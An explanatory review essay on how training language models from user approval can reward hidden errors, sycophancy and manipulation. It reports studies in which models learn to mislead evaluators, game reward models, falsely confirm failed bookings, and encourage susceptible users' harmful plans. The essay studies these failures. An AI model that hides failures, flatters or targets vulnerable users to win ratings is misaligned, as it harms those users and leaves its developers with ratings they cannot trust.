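Training on user approval can raise approval either by reducing failures or by making them harder to notice. If a model fails 20% of the time and users notice half of those failures, it gets 90% approval. If training then removes every failure that users notice, approval reaches 100%, but the model still fails 10% of the time and further ratings can't help correct it. Training could also produce a version that fails 30% of the time but gets 94% approval because users notice only a fifth of its failures. A developer who compares approval rates will release that version, even though it fails more often than the original.

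### How often people notice errors

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured v for short programming tasks. They asked 36 people to write Python functions with a coding agent, which sometimes produced code with a planted defect. Some defects were "silent", meaning the code still passed the checks that participants had to run before submitting it. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), but readily spotted defects that made the checks fail.

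In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more checking than the required minimum, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to review its own work. One function, for example, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would. Participants ran a test that exposed the defect in 35 cases, and misread the result in five of those.

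Asking users how sure they are wouldn't solve the problem, because participants rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect survived. Skill helped more, with the seven advanced programmers fixing 57% of silent defects and the six beginners 17%. But *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) cites a survey in which less experienced developers reported both the largest productivity gains from coding agents and the most trouble reviewing the agents' output.

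People may also check less as models improve. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct answer came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. The defects were planted, so the study measures how well people detect errors, not how often current agents make them.

### Training on approval and hidden errors

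Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval lowers v. One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for the choice. The other was to write a program. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning and had people judge answers and programs produced before and after training. Evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

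The rewards in training came from stand-ins for human approval. For the reading task, one reward model learned from judgements of similar arguments and another from general comparisons of chatbots. For programming, the model was rewarded if its program passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were mistaken |
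|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot comparisons | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Accuracy barely changed, so nearly all the extra approval was undeserved. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the programs after training than before, so the decline wasn't due to less effort. But wrong programs now often passed every test the evaluators wrote, whereas earlier ones had typically failed the first. The programs had also become harder to read.

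Later work casts doubt on the reading results. In *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll checked the code and found that the reward models never received the story. The model in training received only the opening, which in about 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

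They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. They also found that the programming task truncated about a third of the problem descriptions, but would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. Wen and colleagues reply that they withheld the story on purpose, because a hurried judge can't check a long text either. If so, the experiment is a fair illustration of what can happen when the judge lacks the relevant facts, but poor evidence about training in which the judge has them.

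### Ratings based on part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out the theory of such judges. Their rater sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whatever has the higher expected value under that belief. Training on these preferences maximises apparent value, meaning how good the results look to the rater. Two kinds of failure follow, both defined by comparison with the model that is truly best:

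- **Deceptive inflation:** the rater overestimates the results by more on average, and their apparent value is higher.
- **Overjustification:** the rater underestimates the results by less on average, but their true value is lower. The model has paid a real cost to impress.

Neither definition requires the model to intend anything. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student spending the whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

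In their examples, an agent installs software for a user who reads only the log. In one task, installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6 to the user, a reported failure −4, and a hidden failure −6 because it causes trouble later. If the log is silent, the user thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried, which would be worth 0. The user therefore values a silent log at −0.6 on average. In another task, installation always succeeds but normally leaves no message, so the user thinks it equally likely that the agent installed the software or did nothing. The agent can prove its success with a long log, but having to read it reduces the value to the user by 1.

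| What the agent does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and reports errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.7 |
| Succeeds quietly | 6 | 3 |
| Succeeds and writes a long log | 5 | 5 |

Training on the user's preferences favours hiding errors in the first task (deceptive inflation) and writing the long log in the second (overjustification). A more suspicious user would fix the first problem, because training no longer favours hiding errors once she thinks the probability that the agent is hiding them is above two thirds. But suspicion causes the second problem, because if she trusted the agent, she would be happy when it succeeded without writing the long log.

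Lang and colleagues proved that if the model that looks best to the rater isn't truly best, it must show at least one of these two failures compared with a truly best model that doesn't look best. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. It concerns the model that training would reach with unlimited feedback, so collecting more ratings would not prevent these failures.

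A developer who knew exactly what users see and believe could correct their ratings for it, and this correction produced the best behaviour in three of four small tests. It can't always work, because some actions leave no trace the user can see. A successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the developer can't learn from her ratings how much she would mind if she knew. The developer would also need to know each user's beliefs, which vary.

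### Waiting for consequences

Another remedy is to collect feedback later, when the user knows more. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on judgements made either right after the conversation or after the judge had learned how the purchase turned out. The judge was a language model standing in for the user, and the outcomes were simulated. Because these outcomes didn't depend on what the assistant claimed, exaggerating didn't improve the later judgements.

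They then tested the two assistants on 200 people, who had to buy a product with a required feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase had the feature, rated the assistant again, and chose whether to return the item. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable item and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable item, it was the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid.

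| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returns | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings couldn't show whether an assistant misled people, but product returns could. The shop is a favourable case, however, because a product list shows whether a television has 8K resolution. No such list shows how health advice will affect a particular patient. Simulating outcomes can remove the incentive to exaggerate, but it can't supply facts missing from the simulator.

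Feedback based on real consequences is harder to collect. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot's answer, watches for a related event such as a travel booking, and then asks again. Over two weeks, eight participants gave follow-up ratings on 71 conversations. Most changes in their trust were decreases, which they attributed to checking other sources or seeing how things had turned out. This matches the direction the theory predicts, but the sample is too small to establish the size of the effect.

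Some products already record consequences without asking the user. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that training Cursor's coding agent on users' responses led to 2.28% more of its edits persisting in the codebase. An edit that someone soon reverts was probably bad, but a bad edit can also persist because nobody has noticed the defect. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants handed over 43 functions with silent defects, which would have persisted until somebody found the bugs.

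Delayed feedback also applies to an outdated version of the model. If a developer updates a model every five hours, a return that arrives after two weeks concerns a version 67 updates old. Medical advice is harder to evaluate. Suppose better advice raises the share of patients who recover within six months from 60% to 65%. By the rule used earlier for hearts, detecting this takes about 1,500 known outcomes per group. If one patient in ten reports back, the developer needs 15,000 patients per group, and those who report may differ from those who don't.

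### Tests, experts and better displays

When a program can check the result, the developer doesn't have to rely on what the user can see. A query to the restaurant's system, for example, would show whether the booking was made. Tests of code are less conclusive, because they cover only what their author thought of. Agents that write their own tests have the same problem. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that work by typing commands. The agents checked their work almost every time, but they missed 39% of wrong results and wrongly flagged about 10% of correct ones. If 60% of an agent's results are correct, training only on those that pass its own checks would raise the share of correct examples to 78%, which is useful but still leaves more than a fifth of them wrong.

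Experts with unlimited time can catch more failures, but Wen and colleagues consider them too expensive for large-scale training. Experts can still check a small sample to show how much users miss. Suppose they check 400 random results and find 80 failures, 32 of which users had complained about. Then v, the share of failures that users complain about, is 0.4, and a complaint rate of 8% implies a failure rate of 20%. The developer has to repeat the check after each round of training, since training may have changed v. For advice with delayed effects, experts can judge only whether it agrees with current knowledge.

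Developers can also try to make results easier for users to check. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied an agent that operates a web browser. One participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held only two. The researchers then tested three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the types of summary. People who accepted a wrong result often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

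An interface built on the best of these designs helped 12 participants find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in their wrong answer than when they used the original display. A tool like this could make feedback worse if a developer gives more weight to confident approvals.

### Longer tasks

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours between messages from the user. They predict that feedback will become rarer but "crisper", since the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. This is plausible when mistakes are visible in the result. For example, a user who doesn't understand a change to a database can still see that the finished website won't load.

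The opposing view is that mistakes are harder to notice in longer tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on chains of twenty requests taken from the histories of real software projects. Agents that could complete most of the requests in isolation completed only about half of the chains. Verified agent code was nearly as good a basis for further work as human code, so the main problem was that later steps built on unnoticed mistakes. Agents asked to review the work could barely distinguish correct work from incorrect work.

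The reliability of a user's approval depends on how many defects the user notices, especially when one approval covers many edits. Suppose each edit has a 5% chance of containing a defect, and users notice 40% of defects. If users judge edits one at a time, 97% of the edits they approve are sound. If they judge twenty edits together and approve whenever they notice nothing wrong, they approve 67% of the finished tasks, but only 54% of those are free of defects. To make approval of the whole task as reliable as approval of a single edit, users would have to notice 97% of defects. Some defects become obvious once other code depends on them, but the people who missed most of the silent defects in short Python functions had far less code to read than an agent produces in a day.

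## When users reward answers that do not serve them

People can reward the wrong answer even when they have everything they need to judge it. Someone who asks for comments on a weak short story may give a thumbs-up to praise and a thumbs-down to a list of faults, although the list would do more to improve the next draft. If many users react this way, their errors are systematic and don't cancel out, because they favour the same kind of answer.

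### Why more ratings make the problem worse

Suppose a frank answer serves 70% of users and a flattering one serves 60%. Flattery also wins approval from a further 15% of users, whom the answer doesn't serve. Then

visible gap = true gap − flattery bonus = 10 − 15 = −5 points.

The frank answer gets 70% approval and the flattering one gets 75%. The table shows how often a developer who chooses the answer with more approval would end up with the frank one.

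| Ratings of each answer | Without the flattery bonus | With the flattery bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 77% | 35% |
| 100 | 93% | 21% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.6% |

When users tend to rate an answer that serves them poorly above a frank one, the frank answer sometimes still scores higher by chance if there are few ratings. Collecting more ratings reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct the users' bias, so the developer becomes more confident in the wrong choice.

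Random mistakes make a reversal easier. At a flip rate of 0.3, the frank answer's lead shrinks from 10 points to 4, so a flattery bonus of 5 points is enough to put the flattering answer ahead.

A developer can't detect the bonus for flattery from the ratings, because they would show the same 70% and 75% if the flattering answer really were better. A reward model trained on these ratings then extends the error to answers that nobody rated, because it has learned that users approve of praise.

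### Approval, engagement, retention and benefit

Developers have three common measures of how users feel about a model. Immediate approval is a reaction to one answer, such as clicking a heart. Engagement is how much people use the product, and retention is whether they come back later. Benefit is different from all three because it depends on the actual outcomes for users.

Ratings, conversation length and return visits can all favor an assistant that helps the user less. A shopper looking for a jacket that keeps out the rain might add a heart when an assistant compliments her taste, chat for twenty minutes because it keeps asking about her holiday, and return the next day because she enjoyed the conversation, yet still not find a jacket. If another assistant found the right one in a single reply, she would leave at once without rating it and might not need it again for a year.

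Retention is probably the best of the three measures, since most people eventually abandon a product that keeps failing them. But it takes a long time to observe and depends on many things besides the answers. Han and colleagues warn that retention is much harder to predict from a model's replies than an immediate reaction is.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because of their link to retention. They counted new users of Meta's assistant as retained if they were active between 8 and 14 days after their first day. Among people who sent similar numbers of prompts and generated similar numbers of images on their first day, those with a 10-point higher share of replies with hearts had 8% higher odds of retention. A 10-point higher share of replies with thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and a 10-point higher share with thumbs-down was associated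 with 7% lower odds.

This is weak evidence that earning more hearts makes people stay, because users who already like the assistant may both give more hearts and come back more often. Even if hearts caused retention, the effect would be tiny, because only about one reply in a thousand gets one. The largest increase in the experiment, from 0.1% to 0.128% of replies, would raise the odds of retention by about 0.02% at the rate above.

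The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict hearts, using a million replies, a tenth of which had received one. Given one reply that had received a heart and one that hadn't, the model scored the first higher 85% of the time. It was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals, since people seldom give hearts to refusals. Filtering the training data hardly reduced this bias.

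The predictor forecast live results very well. The team calculated the average predicted score of each of ten successive chat models, none of them trained to earn hearts, on the same 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts when Meta tested the models on them. The team concluded that the predictor could help in deciding which models to release, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

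They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chat model, varying only the weight on predicted hearts. In all three, they gave a helpfulness reward a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward a weight of 0.3. Both rewards were trained on annotators' judgements.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from live users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
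| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Violations on safety prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongly refused requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues put the losses in helpfulness at 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary. Converting the score differences into preference rates gives a better idea of their size. A drop of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the original model to the most heart-driven one about 56% of the time. For the milder version, the figure is about 52%.

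The increase in farewells was the clearest sign of reward hacking. The most heart-driven version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. But farewells would account for only about 2 points of the 28-point increase in hearts, because their share of replies rose by about 2 percentage points and replies with "bye" had earned twice as many hearts as average. A bubblier tone was the more widespread change, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

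The predictor's forecasts also remained accurate during training. Its average score rose by 18% and 33%, both within the margin of error of the live results. Users did give more hearts, so a more accurate predictor of hearts wouldn't have helped. The experiment didn't measure whether the cheerier replies were better for the people who received them.

### How the choice of signal changes behaviour

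Both heart-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, because people tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. Training a model to get a reply instead rewards asking more of them. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested several such signals on 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, Meta's public research chatbot. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict it from the conversation so far. The chatbot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the classifier picked one.

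Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the original chatbot's. In the table, the lead is the share of comparisons that the chosen reply won minus the share it lost. A language model labelled the other properties.

| Signal | Lead over original | Asks for information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replies at all | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
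| User replies with 20 or more words | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Reply of 5 or more words, not negative | +8.5 | 60.0% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Reply of 5 or more words, joyful | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting chatbot messages that were likely to get any reply raised the share of controversial messages from 17% to 24.5%, without making people like the messages more. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have provoked users into responding. Selecting for joyful replies halved the share to 8.5%. The percentages come in steps of half a point, so each was probably based on about 200 messages. With so few, the rise could be chance, though the fall probably isn't.

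Long replies from users were the best signal as measured by crowdworkers' preferences, even though a long reply can be a tirade. Joy in users' replies isn't a safe target either. Pang and colleagues point out that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or a user's bad day.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided this behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

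The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says can favour agreeable answers. The company also names changes to the model's memory of past conversations and its use of fresher data as possible contributors. In its early assessment, the changes together weakened the primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. The account describes no experiment that separates the causes, so the sycophancy can't be attributed to the ratings alone.

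Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, which can happen even when the changes together reward flattery. Suppose the primary reward takes 1 point off a flattering answer, and each of two changes adds 0.6. Either change alone leaves flattery with a penalty of 0.4 points, but together they give it a bonus of 0.2.

OpenAI also had no evaluation for sycophancy that could delay a release. The new version did well in automated evaluations, and users in small A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and others worried about its tone, though nobody specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI released it on the basis of the evaluations and A/B tests, and later called that the wrong decision.

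The A/B tests were a poor check because they used some of the same evidence as the training. OpenAI's tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a flattering model will do well both in training that uses those ratings and in a test that counts them. The expert testers' impressions were vaguer, but they didn't depend on what users clicked.

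OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction should help when users tire of flattery, but it will help less when they continue to enjoy it.

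User ratings remained important to OpenAI. In December 2025, Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* described a memo in which Sam Altman, its chief executive, called for "better use of user signals". *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), reported that GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. It added that early versions trained heavily on user signals had improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. If the report is right, the training made the model more popular but not much more capable.

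Side-by-side comparisons cancel out a user's expectations, but not a taste for flattery, because one answer may be more flattering than the other.

### Pushing a reward model too far

Users approved of what training produced in Meta's heart experiment and probably in the GPT-4o update. Training can also go wrong in a way that users dislike, through over-optimisation. This happens when a model's score from a reward model keeps rising while the quality that the score is meant to predict falls.

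Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in an artificial setting. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every step, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human judges, and its score counted as true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained other reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised a chat model to score highly with these smaller models.

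They used two methods. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, in which the chat model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the change in true quality was close to

best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. With best-of-n sampling and invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, true quality peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. At d = 4, the whole gain has disappeared.

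More comparisons and larger reward models both raised true quality and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Penalising KL divergence from the starting model only had the same effect as stopping training earlier. It didn't improve the true quality reached at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

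Ordinary random error can't explain the fall. If a reward model's score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and true quality is also normally distributed, then

share of the predicted gain that is real = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

If true quality and the noise in the score have equal variances, half the predicted gain is real, and the true gain still grows as the score rises. Quality can fall only if extreme errors are more common than this case assumes, or if the errors are concentrated in the kinds of answers that training moves towards. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary conversations that a little enthusiasm is good, then give its highest scores to replies that contain only enthusiasm.

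Later work extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of data. For M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they proved that

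gain in quality ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)).

Here σ is the spread in quality between answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula resembles drawing many answers and keeping the best, where each further draw is less likely to beat the best so far. Increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises the data limit by only 38% if p is 1, or about 80% if p is 0.01. Optimising much further than the data supports risks over-optimisation, so Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow with the logarithm of pM.

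This square-root-of-a-logarithm pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments that used up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the human. It also held when the labels contained random noise. Neither this study nor the one by Gao and colleagues covers flattery, because both define true quality as whatever the simulated human prefers. If real users reward flattery, the answers at the peak of the curve are the ones users approve of most, and they may still not serve those users well.

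### CharacterFlywheel

Nie and colleagues encountered over-optimisation in a live product, Meta's chat characters. Version 12 scored unusually well with the reward model on prompts from user traffic, but it was the only public release that brought no real gain in engagement. It raised engagement breadth by only 0.05% and lowered depth. The team concluded that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model could no longer judge reliably.

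One visible symptom was a surge in emojis in versions 11 and 12. The team responded by changing its instructions to annotators and its mix of data. A separate experiment showed that the reward model wasn't the only cause. The team removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the chat model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

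Version 12's scores went up without a matching rise in engagement, so the live test exposed the problem. Fresher data and a limit on optimisation could help prevent a repeat. Meta's heart-trained models failed differently. They got the hearts they were trained to get, and the version with the most reward hacking would have done best in a live test that counted only hearts.

The team had good reasons to make annotators' comparisons the main reward. They could discard pairs in which one reply was much longer or had many more emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to reward length or emojis. They couldn't do the same with users' reactions. In a small study, predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up largely agreed with the annotator-based reward about which models were better. Even so, Nie and colleagues judged these predictions unsuitable for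 direct use in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer instead. The predictor therefore favours long answers over questions.
- People often click at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictor rewards flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. The predictor can therefore do well by recognising the type of conversation.
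- The predictor pays too much attention to the user's mood in earlier messages and too little to the latest reply.

The last two make a predictor look more accurate than it is, because it can predict a click without evaluating the reply. The team therefore used continuation and thumbs-up only as extra scores when choosing among candidate replies for supervised fine-tuning. A wrong score can spoil some training examples, but the chat model can't learn to exploit the error over thousands of attempts, as it would in reinforcement learning.

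Some of the gains in engagement did not come from learning from feedback. Letting characters generate images on request added 1.7% to breadth in version 9. In version 10, characters began sending images unprompted, which, together with other changes, added a further 2.1%.

Some evidence exists on whether users benefited, but it is mixed. Wrongful refusals in user traffic fell from over 20% to under 5% between the first version and the last, which probably helped most of the people affected. But version 7, the last before the public launch, scored 50.5% on a test of difficult maths, while the Llama model on which the team had built it scored 68.0%. On one coding test, the scores were 66.6% and 86.0%. Because these losses came before the launch, they reflect training for social chat rather than pressure from millions of users. They may matter to a teenager who asks a character for help with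 algebra, even if people who only want company may not mind them.

### Why annotators are not a neutral standard

Developers who favour user feedback can reply that annotators also make systematic errors. Han and colleagues argue that standard training depends on the assumption that annotators represent users, and that this assumption fails when a product has a huge number of users with different goals and values. On this view, the lower helpfulness scores of their heart-trained models may partly reflect differences in taste. Annotators following written guidelines may penalise a warm, chatty reply that a lonely user would find more helpful than a thorough one.

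Annotators also disagree with each other. Nie and colleagues had three people judge the same pairs of replies and trained reward models on their judgments. When all three annotators agreed, the models predicted their judgment about 71% to 73% of the time. On the full set, the models matched a randomly chosen annotator's judgment only 59% to 62% of the time, and some trained models looked no better than an untrained one on this noisier test.

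Nie and colleagues asked Meta's annotators to rank replies by how engaging they were, not by how much they benefited users, so the main reward had the same target as the product's A/B tests. Careful annotation can remove accidental preferences for length or emojis, but it can't make a reward for engagement measure benefit to users.

Users can judge better than trained annotators whether a joke was funny or a tone was welcome. Annotators are better placed to judge a refusal, because a user who wanted help with something dangerous will dislike even a justified one. Neither group's preferences can establish whether a factual claim is true.

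For future work, Han and colleagues suggest combining the two by counting predicted hearts only when a reply also has a high helpfulness score. They expect this to let the model say goodbye when the user would reasonably expect the conversation to end, but not over and over. This rule would be less effective against flattery in an otherwise useful reply. A critique of the weak short story could open with exaggerated praise, list enough faults to count as helpful, and still get a heart for the praise.

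## Models that learn to influence or avoid feedback

A model can get better ratings without giving better answers. Suppose a shopper asks an assistant for a waterproof red jacket under $80, and it can't find one. If it compliments her taste and she gives it a thumbs-up, it has satisfied a preference she already had. If it persuades her that she doesn't need a waterproof jacket, it has raised its rating by changing what she wants. If it keeps asking about sleeve length and never recommends a jacket, it has avoided having a recommendation rated.

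A developer who measures how much users overrate flattery can correct for it. When a model influences how users rate it, the error is harder to correct because its size depends on what the model says, so training can increase it. When a model avoids feedback, every recorded rating can be accurate even though the failures are missing from the record.

### Why training might produce manipulation

The argument that user feedback can teach a model to manipulate users has three premises: training favours whatever raises reward, some users can be led to approve of harm, and the model can distinguish those users from others.

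A model can learn to influence feedback without intending to, because training makes highly rated answers more probable, whatever the reason for the rating. If an answer happens to talk a user out of complaining and gets a good rating, similar answers become more common. The same process also reinforces harmless ways to please users, such as a warmer tone, so a model won't necessarily learn the harmful ones.

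There is some evidence that real users approve of answers that may harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. They also checked user-rated conversations for replies that might distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over personal decisions. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations where this risk was moderate or severe. The ratings don't show whether the conversations harmed anyone.

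Susceptibility may also depend on the model's wording. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects on people's behaviour, and that some effects remained a week later. A model might therefore make users susceptible, as well as identify those who already are.

Identification matters because an answer that pleases a few susceptible users may annoy everyone else. Let q be the probability that a user is susceptible, given everything the model has read about them. Harmful encouragement raises the average rating if

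q × gain with a susceptible user > (1 − q) × loss with anyone else.

If 2% of users are susceptible and the model knows nothing else about them, the gain has to be more than 49 times the loss. But if 90% of susceptible users and only 5% of other users ask for permission to do something risky, the probability q that a user who asks is susceptible is 27%, and the gain has to be only 2.7 times the loss. If further clues raise q to 90%, a gain one ninth the size of the loss is enough.

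### Four simulated settings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this argument on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. Another language model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In a typical round, the researchers sampled 160 conversations, labeled the ten highest-rated thumbs-up and the ten lowest-rated thumbs-down, and trained the model on those 20 with KTO. The updated model then produced the conversations for the next round.

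| Setting | Situation | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants encouragement to do something harmful, such as drink or steal | Encourages it and leaves out the consequences |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, which the user can't see | Says the booking succeeded, casts doubt on the plan, or asks for more details |
| Action advice | A user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leaves out the risks, which makes the user more likely to try it |
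| Political questions | The wording of a question reveals the user's views | Agrees strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

Action advice comes closest to changing the rater, whereas agreeing with someone's politics satisfies an existing preference and a false booking confirmation exploits what the user can't check. In the action-advice setting, the simulation determined whether the user took the risk. Users who did had a good experience and tended to give higher ratings afterwards, so a reply that persuaded more users to take the risk earned a higher reward. Williams and colleagues call what they observed "feedback gaming". They reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such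 as changes to what a person values, and they don't claim to have produced those.

### When only 2% of users are susceptible

In the first experiments, every simulated user gave exploitable feedback. The researchers then repeated the therapy-talk experiment with a mixed population in which most users rated sound advice highly. The model received background notes on each user, and the notes on susceptible users described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

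Training on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations may help explain why so few users were enough. In a batch of 160 conversations, about three would involve a susceptible user. If encouraging those users earned the highest ratings, their conversations would make up three of the ten positive examples.

In a follow-up with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, the only clue in the notes was a favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" in the earlier notes had made it more cautious. In another version, the two groups began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and, because it sometimes misidentified users, in 20% of conversations with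 the others, who would have rated good advice highly.

Paid annotators are harder to target individually. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

### Safety data, filters and standard tests

Adding publicly available safety data to each round of training helped in some settings but did little for therapy talk, even when the data made up 75% of the training examples.

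They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. In different versions, it judged harm using a general instruction, a set of written principles, or a five-point scale. Another version used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was best in every setting.

In booking assistance, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users from booking. It might ask someone flying to New York whether they really wanted to go in that weather. The filter often missed this, even though it had access to the failed tool call and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception.

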